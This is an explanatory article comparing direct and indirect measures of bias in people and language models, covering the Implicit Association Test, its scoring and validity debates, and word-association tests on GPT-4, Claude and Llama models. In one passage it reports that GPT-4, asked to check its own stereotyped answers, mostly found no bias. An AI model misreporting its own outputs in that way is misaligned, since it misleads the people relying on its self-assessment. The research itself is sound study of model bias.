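# Implicit and Explicit Preferences in Language Models

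## Direct and indirect measures of a preference

People use language models to answer questions, compare job applicants and judge writing, so it matters whether a model favours some people or texts over others. Researchers measure these preferences directly, by asking the model, or indirectly, by giving it another task and inferring what it favours from how it does that task. The two methods often give different results.

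Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagrees with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". They then had GPT-4 write short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, told it that the two were running a workshop on weddings and a workshop on management, and asked who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. Seven of the eight models in the study showed this tendency to a similar degree. The exception was Llama2Chat-7B, a small model from Meta. When the researchers had GPT-4 check its own responses for bias, it mostly found none. The tests were run in spring 2024 on models that are now old, but *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same mismatch between direct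 and indirect measures in somewhat later models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

### The basic terms

With a direct measure of a preference, the researcher asks about the preference itself, for example by asking someone how warmly they feel towards a group, or asking GPT-4 to agree or disagree with a sentence about women managers. With an indirect measure, the researcher infers the preference from the response to some other question. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, the article that gave this branch of psychology its name, write that if the subject understands that a question concerns A, and the researcher uses the answer to learn about B, the answer is a direct measure of A and an indirect measure of B. In one experiment that they cite, male students rated an essay more highly when a photograph showed its female author to be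 attractive. The rating was a direct measure of the students' opinion of the essay and an indirect measure of their attitude to good looks. Similarly, GPT-4's answer about the workshops concerns the staffing of two events, but it is also an indirect measure of whether the model links men with management.

An explicit preference is one that a person or model states when asked. An implicit preference is one that a researcher infers from an indirect measure. Psychologists call a difference between the two a dissociation.

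An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable disposition towards a person, a place, a policy or some other social object. A stereotype is a set of beliefs about the traits of a social group, and it can be both flattering and unflattering. Greenwald and Banaji give the example of cheerleaders, who are stereotyped as attractive and unintelligent. Sending Ben to the management workshop fits a stereotype, but it does not show that GPT-4 has a more favourable attitude to men. In people, attitudes and stereotypes can favour different groups. Greenwald and Banaji cite several studies in which people felt more warmly towards women than men, and others in which people rated the same achievement lower when a woman's name was on it.

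### Why psychologists stopped relying on questions

For decades psychologists measured attitudes by asking about them. Greenwald and Banaji reviewed every 1989 issue of four social psychology journals and found 47 studies that measured an attitude. All 47 used a direct measure, and only six also used an indirect one.

One objection to this practice is that people may hide what they think, since someone asked about race usually knows which answer others approve of. Fazio and Olson (2003), in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*, say the main appeal of indirect measures is that they avoid the pressure to give the approved answer. A deeper objection came from research on memory. People who have glanced over a list of words later tend to complete word fragments with words from that list, even when they are poor at recalling or recognising them. Greenwald and Banaji argued that attitudes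 can work the same way, with past experience shaping a judgement even though the person cannot trace the influence. Even an honest person could not report such an attitude, so only an indirect measure would find it.

Banaji took this second view of people whose stated opinions differed from their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how fast people sort words or pictures. She said in Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002) that these people "truly believe that their attitude is neutral". The difference can be large. Greenwald and Lai's review *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020) reports that among 732,881 people who took a race test online, the stated preference for White over Black people averaged 0.31 standard deviations from neutral, while the preference indicated by the IAT averaged 0.86.

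A gap between direct and indirect measures does not show which objection was right. Fazio and Olson point out that it may arise because people have no access to their associations, or because they have access but would rather not admit what they find. The two kinds of measure tend to correlate weakly when the subject is prejudice, while early studies of mundane, uncontroversial subjects found that they agreed. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if reluctance explains at least part of the gap, though it does not rule out lack of access.

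For this reason Fazio and Olson applied the word "implicit" to the measure and not to the attitude. Greenwald and Banaji had originally defined an implicit attitude as one that people fail to identify through introspection, but by 2017, as Greenwald and Lai recount, they too used "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured". Not all writers on language models use the word this way. For example, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), describes implicit bias as subtle, unconscious and automatic. Bai and colleagues warn that indirect measurement does not assess whether anything is conscious, in models or in people. Their usage is safer, because the workshop answers are evidence about how GPT-4 assigns workshops and perhaps about its associations, but not about awareness.

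### How a language model comes to an answer

The two objections to direct questions do not apply unchanged to a language model, because it arrives at its answers differently from a person. Developers first train a network to predict text. The network receives a passage from a very large collection of writing, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and is adjusted slightly according to what actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the way such text usually continues. To predict well, it must learn which words tend to appear together, including which words tend to appear with particular names and groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that much simpler programs, which learn from ordinary text and represent a word's meaning by the words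 found near it, show associations resembling people's IAT results.

Developers then adjust the base model through alignment training, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows requests and declines some of them. Bai and colleagues write that base models often produced openly biased text and that alignment training suppresses blatant racism and sexism. All eight models they tested had gone through this training. A rater would immediately mark down a sentence disparaging women managers, but would probably see nothing wrong with a single sensible-looking answer about who should run a workshop.

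Users interact with a model through a prompt, the text it responds to. A company that builds a product on a model often adds a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation and may tell the model who it is and how to behave. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its prompt. The effect of a system prompt on a model's choices has to be measured by experiment, and it is not always the intended one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) wrote each model's own stated ranking of sixteen values into its system prompt and then gave it dilemmas to resolve. The models' choices did not reliably move closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

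Chance also affects the answer, because the software usually picks each next piece of text by a random draw that follows the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce Ben in one run and Julia in the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely pieces. Researchers can also switch the draw off and always take the most likely piece, as Mahajan and colleagues did.

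Finally, a model starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones, unless the surrounding software copies notes from them into the prompt. When GPT-4 assigned the workshops, it had no record of having disagreed with anything about women managers. This is convenient for researchers, who can ask the same model the same question a thousand times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

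### A preference as a tilt over many choices

In this sense, a model prefers one thing to another if its outputs consistently favor the first over many comparable occasions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and explains that this leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. On this definition, a model can have a preference without wanting or enjoying anything.

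Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies these terms to language models, using "stated" for the principles a model gives in reply to a general question and "revealed" for the choices it makes in a concrete scenario. This distinction overlaps with the one between explicit and implicit preferences but is not the same. Wang and colleagues count a choice as revealing a preference only if the model must then carry out the task it chose, and the purpose of the test can be obvious. An indirect measure requires a question about something other than the preference being measured, and the answer need not have consequences. A single experiment can meet both conditions. When Wang and colleagues offered models pairs of questions and had them answer the one they picked, all twenty models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would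 be unwelcome, although they were never asked about unwelcome truths.

A single choice cannot show that a model has a preference. Suppose a model reads two CVs, one headed Claire and one headed Mark, and recommends Mark for an interview. The model may have picked Mark by chance, or because his CV was better. His CV may also have come first, and many models have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. To separate these causes from a preference between the names, the researcher writes 100 pairs of CVs and shows the model each pair four times, so that each CV appears once under each name in each position.

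That makes 400 choices. A model that always picks the better CV will pick Mark exactly 200 times, since each CV has his name half the time. A model that always picks the first CV will also pick him 200 times. A model that picks at random will pick him between 180 and 220 times in about 95 percent of such experiments, and 260 or more times in about one in a billion. If the researcher had always put Mark first, a model that always picks the first CV would have picked him all 400 times. Even a result of 260 would concern only two names, and a conclusion about men and women would require many more.

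Real studies follow the same logic on a larger scale. Bai and colleagues had the model write new profiles before each decision, varied the names and the wording, and scored a decision 1 if it went against the marginalised group and 0 if it went the other way. An even-handed model would average 0.5. They used 33,600 different prompts in all. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and then estimated the remaining position bias so as to remove it. Their tool was the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method of turning paired choices into scores. With a term added for position, it can take this form:

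log (p / (1 − p)) = β₁ − β₂ + α

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the option listed first, β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two options, and α is the advantage of being listed first. If the options are equally strong, the model is equally likely to choose either one only if α is zero, and α was far from zero for several of the twenty models.

A position bias can be so strong that there is no preference left to measure. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), thirty models chose between a short-term and a long-term option, with the options listed in both orders. Over horizons of one to five years, several model families often switched their choice when the order changed. A steady overall ranking can also hide real differences between conversations. Models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings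 better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself, any of which may apply in a given conversation. Mark's 65 percent could come from a mild preference in every run, or from a strong preference in some runs and the opposite preference in others.

Direct measures also need care, because their results can depend on which answers the models are allowed to give. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare the sixteen values in pairs, then checked the resulting rankings against how the same models resolved 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, excluding those answers raised the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 means identical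 order and 0 means no relation. Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

Direct and indirect measures of a model's preferences may therefore disagree because the questions take different forms, or because alignment training changed the model's answers to one kind of question but not the other. Neither explanation exactly matches the case of a person who hides an attitude or is unaware of it. GPT-4, for example, disagreed with the sentence about women managers but gave the management workshop to Ben. It is unclear what researchers can learn about a model when the two measures disagree in this way.

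## The Implicit Association Test in people and how well it works

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998). The IAT became the best-known indirect measure in psychology, and researchers later adapted it for language models. Hundreds of studies have compared people's scores with their behaviour, so psychologists know much more about the IAT than about the versions for models.

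### How the test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz explained the Implicit Association Test with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to every male face or male name that appears on a screen and "goodbye" to every female one, which is easy. The rule then changes to "hello" for male faces and female names, and "goodbye" for female faces and male names. Most people slow down or make mistakes because they link male names with male faces. The amount of slowing indicates how strong the link is, without the researcher having to ask about it.

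In the race version, people sort two kinds of item by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. Some items are first names common among White or Black Americans, and the others are pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "lucky" or "poison". The 1998 test had five steps. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the usual later form, which has seven blocks of trials. For race it runs as follows:

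| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White names | Black names |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | Black names | White names |
| 6 | 20 | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 |

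Half of the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order. Someone who is faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7 associates White names with pleasantness more strongly than they do Black names. The result is always relative, so it could come from warmth towards White people, coldness towards Black people, or some of each.

In the first experiment, which used uncontroversial material, 32 students sorted flowers and insects in one test and musical instruments and weapons in another. They were faster when flowers or instruments shared a key with pleasant words, by an average of 223 milliseconds if they did that pairing first and 129 if they did it second. In the next experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students each found it easier to pair their own group's surnames with pleasant words. In the last experiment, White students who described themselves as unprejudiced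 were faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz also asked the students in the first experiment how they felt about the same objects. The correlation between their answers and their IAT scores averaged only .19. The researchers took this as a sign that the two kinds of test measure different things, but they also noted that nearly everyone likes flowers more than insects, which leaves little variation for any test to detect.

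### From reaction times to a score

The 1998 scoring method compared average reaction times in the two combined tasks. This exaggerates the scores of people who are generally slow, because their reaction times also vary more. To find a better formula, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji used results from a public website where anyone could take an IAT. On four of the site's tests, scores from the older methods had correlations of .16 to .30 with a person's average reaction time.

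They recommended a new score, called D, which measures the difference in units of the person's own variability. The calculation first drops any response that took longer than ten seconds. It leaves out a person altogether if more than a tenth of the responses took under 300 milliseconds, since people who answer that fast are often not reading. In one data set they were wrong on 36 percent of trials, against 9 percent for everyone else. A wrong answer counts as the average time for correct answers in its block plus 600 milliseconds, so one mistake in a block of 20 adds about 30 milliseconds to the block's average. The rest is arithmetic:

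D = ½ × [ (M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇ ]

M₃ is the mean reaction time in block 3, and so on. SD₃,₆ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the reaction times in all trials of blocks 3 and 6 combined.

Suppose Anna takes a shortened test with only four trials in each of these blocks and makes no mistakes. Her times in block 3 are 450, 650, 750 and 950 milliseconds (mean 700), and in block 6 they are 550, 750, 850 and 1,050 (mean 800). The difference between the means is 100, the standard deviation of all eight times is 200, and 100 divided by 200 is 0.5. In block 4 her times are 420, 640, 680 and 940 (mean 670), and in block 7 they are 460, 720, 760 and 980 (mean 730). The difference is 60 and the standard deviation is again 200, which gives 0.3. Her D score is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

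Now suppose that Anna's father takes twice as long as she does on every trial. His differences double to 200 and 120 milliseconds, but his standard deviations also double, so his D score is also 0.4. In the website data, the versions of D that add 600 milliseconds for an error had almost no correlation with average speed. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had found the IAT to be contaminated by general speed, and the problem disappeared when they used D.

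Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji chose among scoring formulas partly by how well the scores agreed with people's stated attitudes, which is an odd criterion for a test meant to find what people do not say. They argued that a better ruler should raise the correlation between measured height and weight, because height contributes to both, and that associations should likewise contribute to both IAT scores and stated attitudes. With D, the formula they chose, IAT scores and stated attitudes correlated at about .78 for a test comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore, .36 for race and .17 for age.

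The D score still depends somewhat on the test procedure. On the test linking men with science, people who did the stereotypical pairing first got higher scores, although extra practice in the middle of the test can nearly remove this effect. People who had taken an IAT before tended to score closer to zero.

### How steady the scores are

Internal consistency is the agreement between different parts of the same test. For the race IAT, D scores from blocks 3 and 6 correlated at about .56 with D scores from blocks 4 and 7. The full test is more reliable than either part because it is longer. The usual correction for length raises the figure to about .7, which is acceptable for comparing groups but low for judging an individual.

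A person who retakes the test should also get a similar score. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek report in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (2015) that the correlation between first and second scores is typically .5 to .6. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and critic of the test, gives lower figures in *Defund implicit bias research* (2020), on his blog Replication Index. He cites a study with a correlation of .4 between tests taken a few hours apart, and a larger one with correlations of .22 to .30 over a few days.

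If the retest correlation is .5 and a person scores one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their next score is half a standard deviation above average, with a 28 percent chance that it will be below average. If the correlation is .25, that chance is 40 percent. The average score of a thousand people is much more reliable, because the random errors mostly cancel out.

### Whether scores predict behaviour

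Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. Three large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated it for the IAT: the third part of *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009), *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013), and *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018).

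| Meta-analysis | Subject | Reports | People | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | Nine areas, including race, politics, shopping and drug use | 122 | 14,900 | .27 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 46 | 5,433 | .14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Behaviour towards social groups of all kinds | 217 | 36,071 | .10 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a score accounts for. That share is about 7 percent for the 2009 figure, 2 percent for the 2013 figure and 1 percent for the 2018 figure.

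In the 2009 analysis, questionnaires predicted behaviour better than the IAT overall, with an average correlation of .36. The results for race drew attention because the IAT predicted behaviour better there, with a correlation of .24 against .12 for questionnaires. This suggested that the test could detect prejudice that people would not admit, and lawyers and trainers took up the idea.

Oswald and colleagues re-examined the studies of race and ethnicity and counted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination, whether or not the original researchers had expected a correlation. They kept multiple results from the same group of people separate, where the 2009 analysis had averaged them. They also corrected mistakes in the earlier data, including a result based on fabricated data. They found that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. Its correlation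 was .13 both with judgements of other people and with opinions on policy. For subtle behaviour, such as posture and facial expression, the correlation was .07, and the margin of error included zero. This was surprising because some theories held that an automatic association should show most clearly in behaviour that people do not control. The correlation was high only for brain activity, at .42, and that figure came from eight small samples.

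Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek attributed most of the gap between the two analyses to which results each one included. One hundred correlations were identical in both analyses and averaged .26. The 2013 analysis also included 52 that the 2009 rules would have excluded, and these averaged .03. Many of the added results measured only how people treated White people, without comparing it to how they treated Black people. When the three researchers applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data on race, the average rose to .20.

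If a race IAT score does not predict how people treat White people, excluding those results makes the test look better than it is. One reason to exclude them is that the original researchers did not expect them to show a correlation and sometimes included them only as a control. But Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that this expectation has no strong basis in theory, because the score depends as much on associations with White people as on associations with Black people.

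Kurdi and colleagues, whose team included Greenwald and Banaji, covered the largest number of studies and found the lowest average correlation, below even the critics' figure. They put more weight on the variation between studies, estimating that the true correlation in a comparable study could plausibly fall anywhere from −.14 to .32. Most studies were also too small to reliably detect a correlation of .10, which takes about 780 participants. Half had 40 or fewer.

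They then looked for what the more successful studies had in common. Correlations were higher when the outcome compared two groups, such as donations to a Black and a White student organisation, which makes sense because the IAT also compares two groups. Thirteen studies met this condition and also set out mainly to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or one similar variant, used attributes that were clear opposites, and measured a behaviour that closely matched the test. Their correlations averaged .37, while those of six studies at the other extreme averaged .02.

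The .37 correlation is encouraging but uncertain. Its margin of error runs from .18 to .54, and Kurdi and colleagues chose the conditions after seeing which ones went with higher correlations. They acknowledge that researchers may present the link with behaviour as a study's main subject after it has turned out well. The match between test and behaviour also made a significant difference when coders who knew the results rated it, but not when a coder who did not know them rated the same studies.

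### Whether small correlations matter

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied to the critics that a small correlation can have large consequences if it affects many people, or the same people many times. In their main example, police stops in New York, they assume that officers' IAT scores correlate at .148, Oswald and colleagues' estimate for race, with how much more often they stop Black people than White people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the gap would shrink by about 10,000 stops a year, or 5.7 percent of all stops. In their example of repeated events, members of one group have a 99 percent chance of succeeding each time, and members of another have a 98 percent chance. After 25 events, 78 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second will have succeeded every time. They also cite a trial in which aspirin cut the rate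 of heart attacks from 2.16 to 1.27 percent, although the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only .035.

The critics' reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), describes these as small effects "of unknown societal significance". It argues that all the meta-analyses show that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly and explain at most a small fraction of it. Schimmack adds in Replication Index that Greenwald himself urged researchers in 1975 to decide in advance which effects were too close to zero to count.

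The arithmetic in these examples is correct, but some of the assumptions are doubtful. The aspirin figure comes from a randomised trial, so it measures a causal effect. The police example assumes that the officers' associations cause the stops and that a correlation found mostly in laboratories holds on the street.

Kurdi and colleagues' hiring example has a different problem. They imagine an equally qualified man and woman competing for each of 5.7 million job openings, and calculate that a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of the jobs. But the correlation only shows that managers with higher bias scores choose men more often than managers with lower scores. Managers as a whole could still choose men half the time or less.

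### Whether changing the scores changes behaviour

If the associations that the IAT measures cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers tried to change results on the IAT and other indirect measures. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested against each other, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

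The scores changed, but often only slightly, by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Forscher and colleagues found the largest changes after procedures that paired concepts together, gave people a goal or tired them mentally. Procedures that induced a mood or a sense of threat changed scores the least. The changes in behaviour were trivial. The changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour or stated attitudes, although we would expect them to if the associations were the cause. The published effects on the scores also seemed to be larger than the true ones.

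This is limited evidence against a simple causal account. Most of the studies tried a brief procedure in a single session, usually on university students. A few minutes of training may be too little to change behaviour, and the measures of behaviour may be too noisy to detect a small change. The procedures may also have changed how people did the test without changing the associations. Calvin Lai, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior* that the data cannot yet distinguish between the possible explanations. Patrick Forscher says in *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, published by the same outlet, that policymakers should not rely on this research in its current state.

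### What counts as zero, and as strong

An IAT score of zero means that someone was equally fast at both pairings. Hart Blanton and James Jaccard argued in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* (2006) that nobody had shown that such a person has no preference, or that the labels attached to higher scores were accurate. The public website told visitors that they had a "strong", "medium", "slight" or "little or no" association. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji explain that these labels follow a statistical convention, under which a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that convention, Anna's 0.4 would be "slight". The convention is based on the size of a difference relative to its spread, not on how people with such scores treat others.

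Greenwald and two colleagues argued in reply to Blanton and Jaccard, in the same journal, that a scale gets its meaning from the behaviour and stated attitudes that its scores predict. This is reasonable, but it makes the scale's meaning depend on the predictive evidence, which is weak for race.

There is also direct evidence that a score of zero may not mean no preference. Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) discusses studies in which people took a short race IAT and also decided which applicants to accept. On average their IAT scores favoured White people, but their decisions slightly favoured Black applicants. People may have corrected for their associations when deciding, or an average person with no racial preference may still score above zero. The data fit both explanations, so they do not show which score means no preference.

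The score may also reflect things other than associations. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* (2022), an editorial, notes that people may find a shortcut for sorting the items, and that they differ in how well they can override an association to give the correct answer. Schimmack estimates in Replication Index that at most 20 percent of the variation in race IAT scores reflects real differences in racial attitudes. For this reason, he objects to telling website visitors about their hidden attitudes. Defenders point out that the website warned visitors that it did not guarantee the results. It also told them that many people with an automatic preference for White people are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense of endorsing discrimination. These warnings answer part of the objection, but visitors told that their preference is "strong" are still likely to treat the result as conclusive.

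### What both sides accept

Defenders and critics of the IAT now agree that its average correlation with intergroup behaviour is between about .1 and .2, and both advise against using one IAT to judge one person. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn that using the test to pick out people likely to discriminate would misclassify too many people. Kurdi and colleagues write that they have always advised against using it to decide whom to hire or admit, and hope that a better method will replace it. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias*, argues that the criticisms do not invalidate indirect measures, but that researchers should treat results from a single test as preliminary until others replicate them.

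Researchers still disagree about whether the IAT adds anything to a questionnaire. Kurdi and colleagues found that each predicted a similarly small amount of behaviour that the other missed, while the 2022 editorial calls the IAT's contribution beyond questionnaires negligible. Kurdi and colleagues had to estimate the reliability of most tests in their data, because only 20 percent of the studies reported it for the IAT, and they describe their result as tentative.

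## Word-association tests given to language models

The IAT infers associations from reaction times, which have no obvious equivalent in a computer program. Researchers looking for the same associations in programs started instead with the numbers that programs use to represent words.

### Associations between word vectors

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large collection of text so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. "Coffee" is close to "tea" and far from "gravel", for example. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

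In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used this measure to build a version of the IAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It needs the same four lists of words as an IAT, for example flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words. For each flower or insect w, the test takes the average cosine with the pleasant words and subtracts the average cosine with the unpleasant ones:

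s(w) = mean cos(w, pleasant) − mean cos(w, unpleasant)

If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with pleasant words and 0.10 with unpleasant ones, its s is 0.20. If "wasp" has 0.05 and 0.20, its s is −0.15. The test then compares the two groups:

d = [ mean s(flowers) − mean s(insects) ] / SD

SD is the standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects, so d gives the difference in standard deviations, much as the D score does for reaction times.

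Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan applied the test to vectors learned from ordinary web pages and reproduced several well-known IAT results. Pleasant words were closer to flowers than to insects, and closer to names common among White Americans than to names common among Black Americans. Men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family. A program could evidently pick up these associations from text alone, without anyone meaning to teach them.

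### Why newer models needed a different test

The test requires access to a model's word vectors, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those of their chat models. The vectors also do not by themselves determine what a model will write. In a large model, a word has a different vector at each layer, and these vectors depend on the surrounding text. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute probabilities for the next word, and alignment training changes those probabilities. Bai and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only a prompt and the model's reply.

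They also compared it with the older method. Because GPT-4's internal vectors are not public, they used vectors from two other OpenAI models that are available to developers. Scores from the two methods correlated at .36 across single prompts and at .72 across the averages for each stereotype. With Llama 3 8B Chat, an open model from Meta, they could examine the vectors at all 32 layers. The stereotype averages correlated at .73 with scores from layer 13, but only at .30 with scores from the last layer, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The .73 is probably somewhat inflated, since it is the highest of 32 correlations. The two methods give related results, but a researcher could not safely replace one with the other.

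### The prompt and the formula

The prompt contains a shuffled list of words and two names or group labels, with instructions to write one of the names or labels after each word. A test of gender and careers might use the names Julia and Ben and a list that mixes words such as "wedding" and "office". The prompt includes no request for an opinion about men or women.

For the version that pairs "girl" and "boy" with school subjects, the score is

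bias = N(girl, hum) / [N(girl, hum) + N(girl, sci)] + N(boy, sci) / [N(boy, hum) + N(boy, sci)] − 1

N(girl, hum) is the number of humanities subjects the model gave to "girl", N(girl, sci) the number of science subjects, and so on. The first fraction is the share of the girl's subjects that are humanities, and the second is the share of the boy's subjects that are sciences. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no tilt either way, and −1 means every pairing goes against it.

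Bai and colleagues print one of GPT-4's answers to this test. GPT-4 paired "girl" with English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" with physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the seven subjects paired with "girl" are humanities and five of the seven paired with "boy" are sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

A model that randomly assigned seven subjects to each label would score 0.43 or higher about 14 percent of the time, so the researchers ran each version of each test 50 times per model, reordering the words each time. GPT-4's average score for gender and science in the main run was 0.68, so the printed answer showed a weaker association than average.

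Studies differ in how they calculate the score. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones divide by the number of words in each category instead of the number given to each name. Suppose a model gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words. Julia then has four words and Ben has ten. The formula above gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35, while dividing by the size of the categories gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The two scores are equal whenever each name gets half of the words.

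### Results for eight models

Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from research on people: nine about race or origin, four about gender and sexuality, three about religion, and five about age, illness, disability, weight and food. They ran four versions of each test 50 times on each of eight models, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The table shows each model's average score over all 21 stereotypes, from the figures in their supplement. The number at the end of some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

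| Model | Main version | Range over four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

Larger models tended to have higher scores. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models can represent more complex associations, and that alignment training may have erased some of these from the smaller models. Small models could also score low for other reasons. A model that does the task badly and pairs words more or less at random will score close to zero. Llama 2 Chat 7B refused some of the tests altogether, including the one on guilt, and the averages count a refusal as zero, the same as an even-handed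 answer.

The researchers rank race as the area with the strongest bias, followed by gender, health and religion. They ranked by t value, which also grows with the number of answers. A plain average of the supplement's scores over all four versions gives 0.30 for race, 0.28 for health, 0.23 for gender and 0.15 for religion. The paper reports bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the supplement's tables for the four versions mark only 15, 17, 15 and 15 as biased.

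### How much depends on the words

The high scores for race depended on the labels used. In the main version, the eight models averaged 0.71 when the labels were "black" and "white" and the words were pleasant or unpleasant, and 0.78 on the skin tone test. GPT-4 almost always paired "white" with pleasant words and "black" with unpleasant ones, and in the answer that Bai and colleagues print, it did so for all sixteen words. The models also tended to assign words about guilt and weapons to "black", averaging 0.49 on both tests. But when the labels were typical family names, the averages for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab names lay between −0.11 and −0.02, which is no bias or a slight one in the other direction.

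One explanation is that "black" and "dark" have many unpleasant uses unrelated to people, a point Apsel and Jones make about words for skin tone. This would account for part of the score on pleasant and unpleasant words, but it is less convincing for weapons. The names may also be poor labels. The researchers' examples include "Johnson" for Black Americans and "Miller" for White Americans, and a model could hardly infer much about race from either. The scores therefore show a strong association with the word "black", but it is unclear how far this extends to Black people.

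GPT-4's score on a single test can vary widely between versions of that test. For Arab names, it was 0.56 in a pilot study, −1 in the main version, and between 0.12 and 0.21 in the other three. For gender and careers, it was 0.76, 0.92 and 0.90 in three versions, but 0.17 when the researchers used synonyms. GPT-4's average over all the tests barely changed, so that average, like the average IAT score of a large group, is much more reliable than a single result.

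When a system prompt instructed GPT-4 to treat people of different races, religions, ages and so on equally, its average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. GPT-4o scored about as high as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 after what the company described as extensive outside testing for bias and other risks.

### The same model on direct tests

Bai and colleagues also gave GPT-4 three existing tests that look for bias more openly. The first, the Bias Benchmark for QA, asks questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, did not work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information 98 percent of the time. Its lowest score was 94 percent, on both the age and religion questions.

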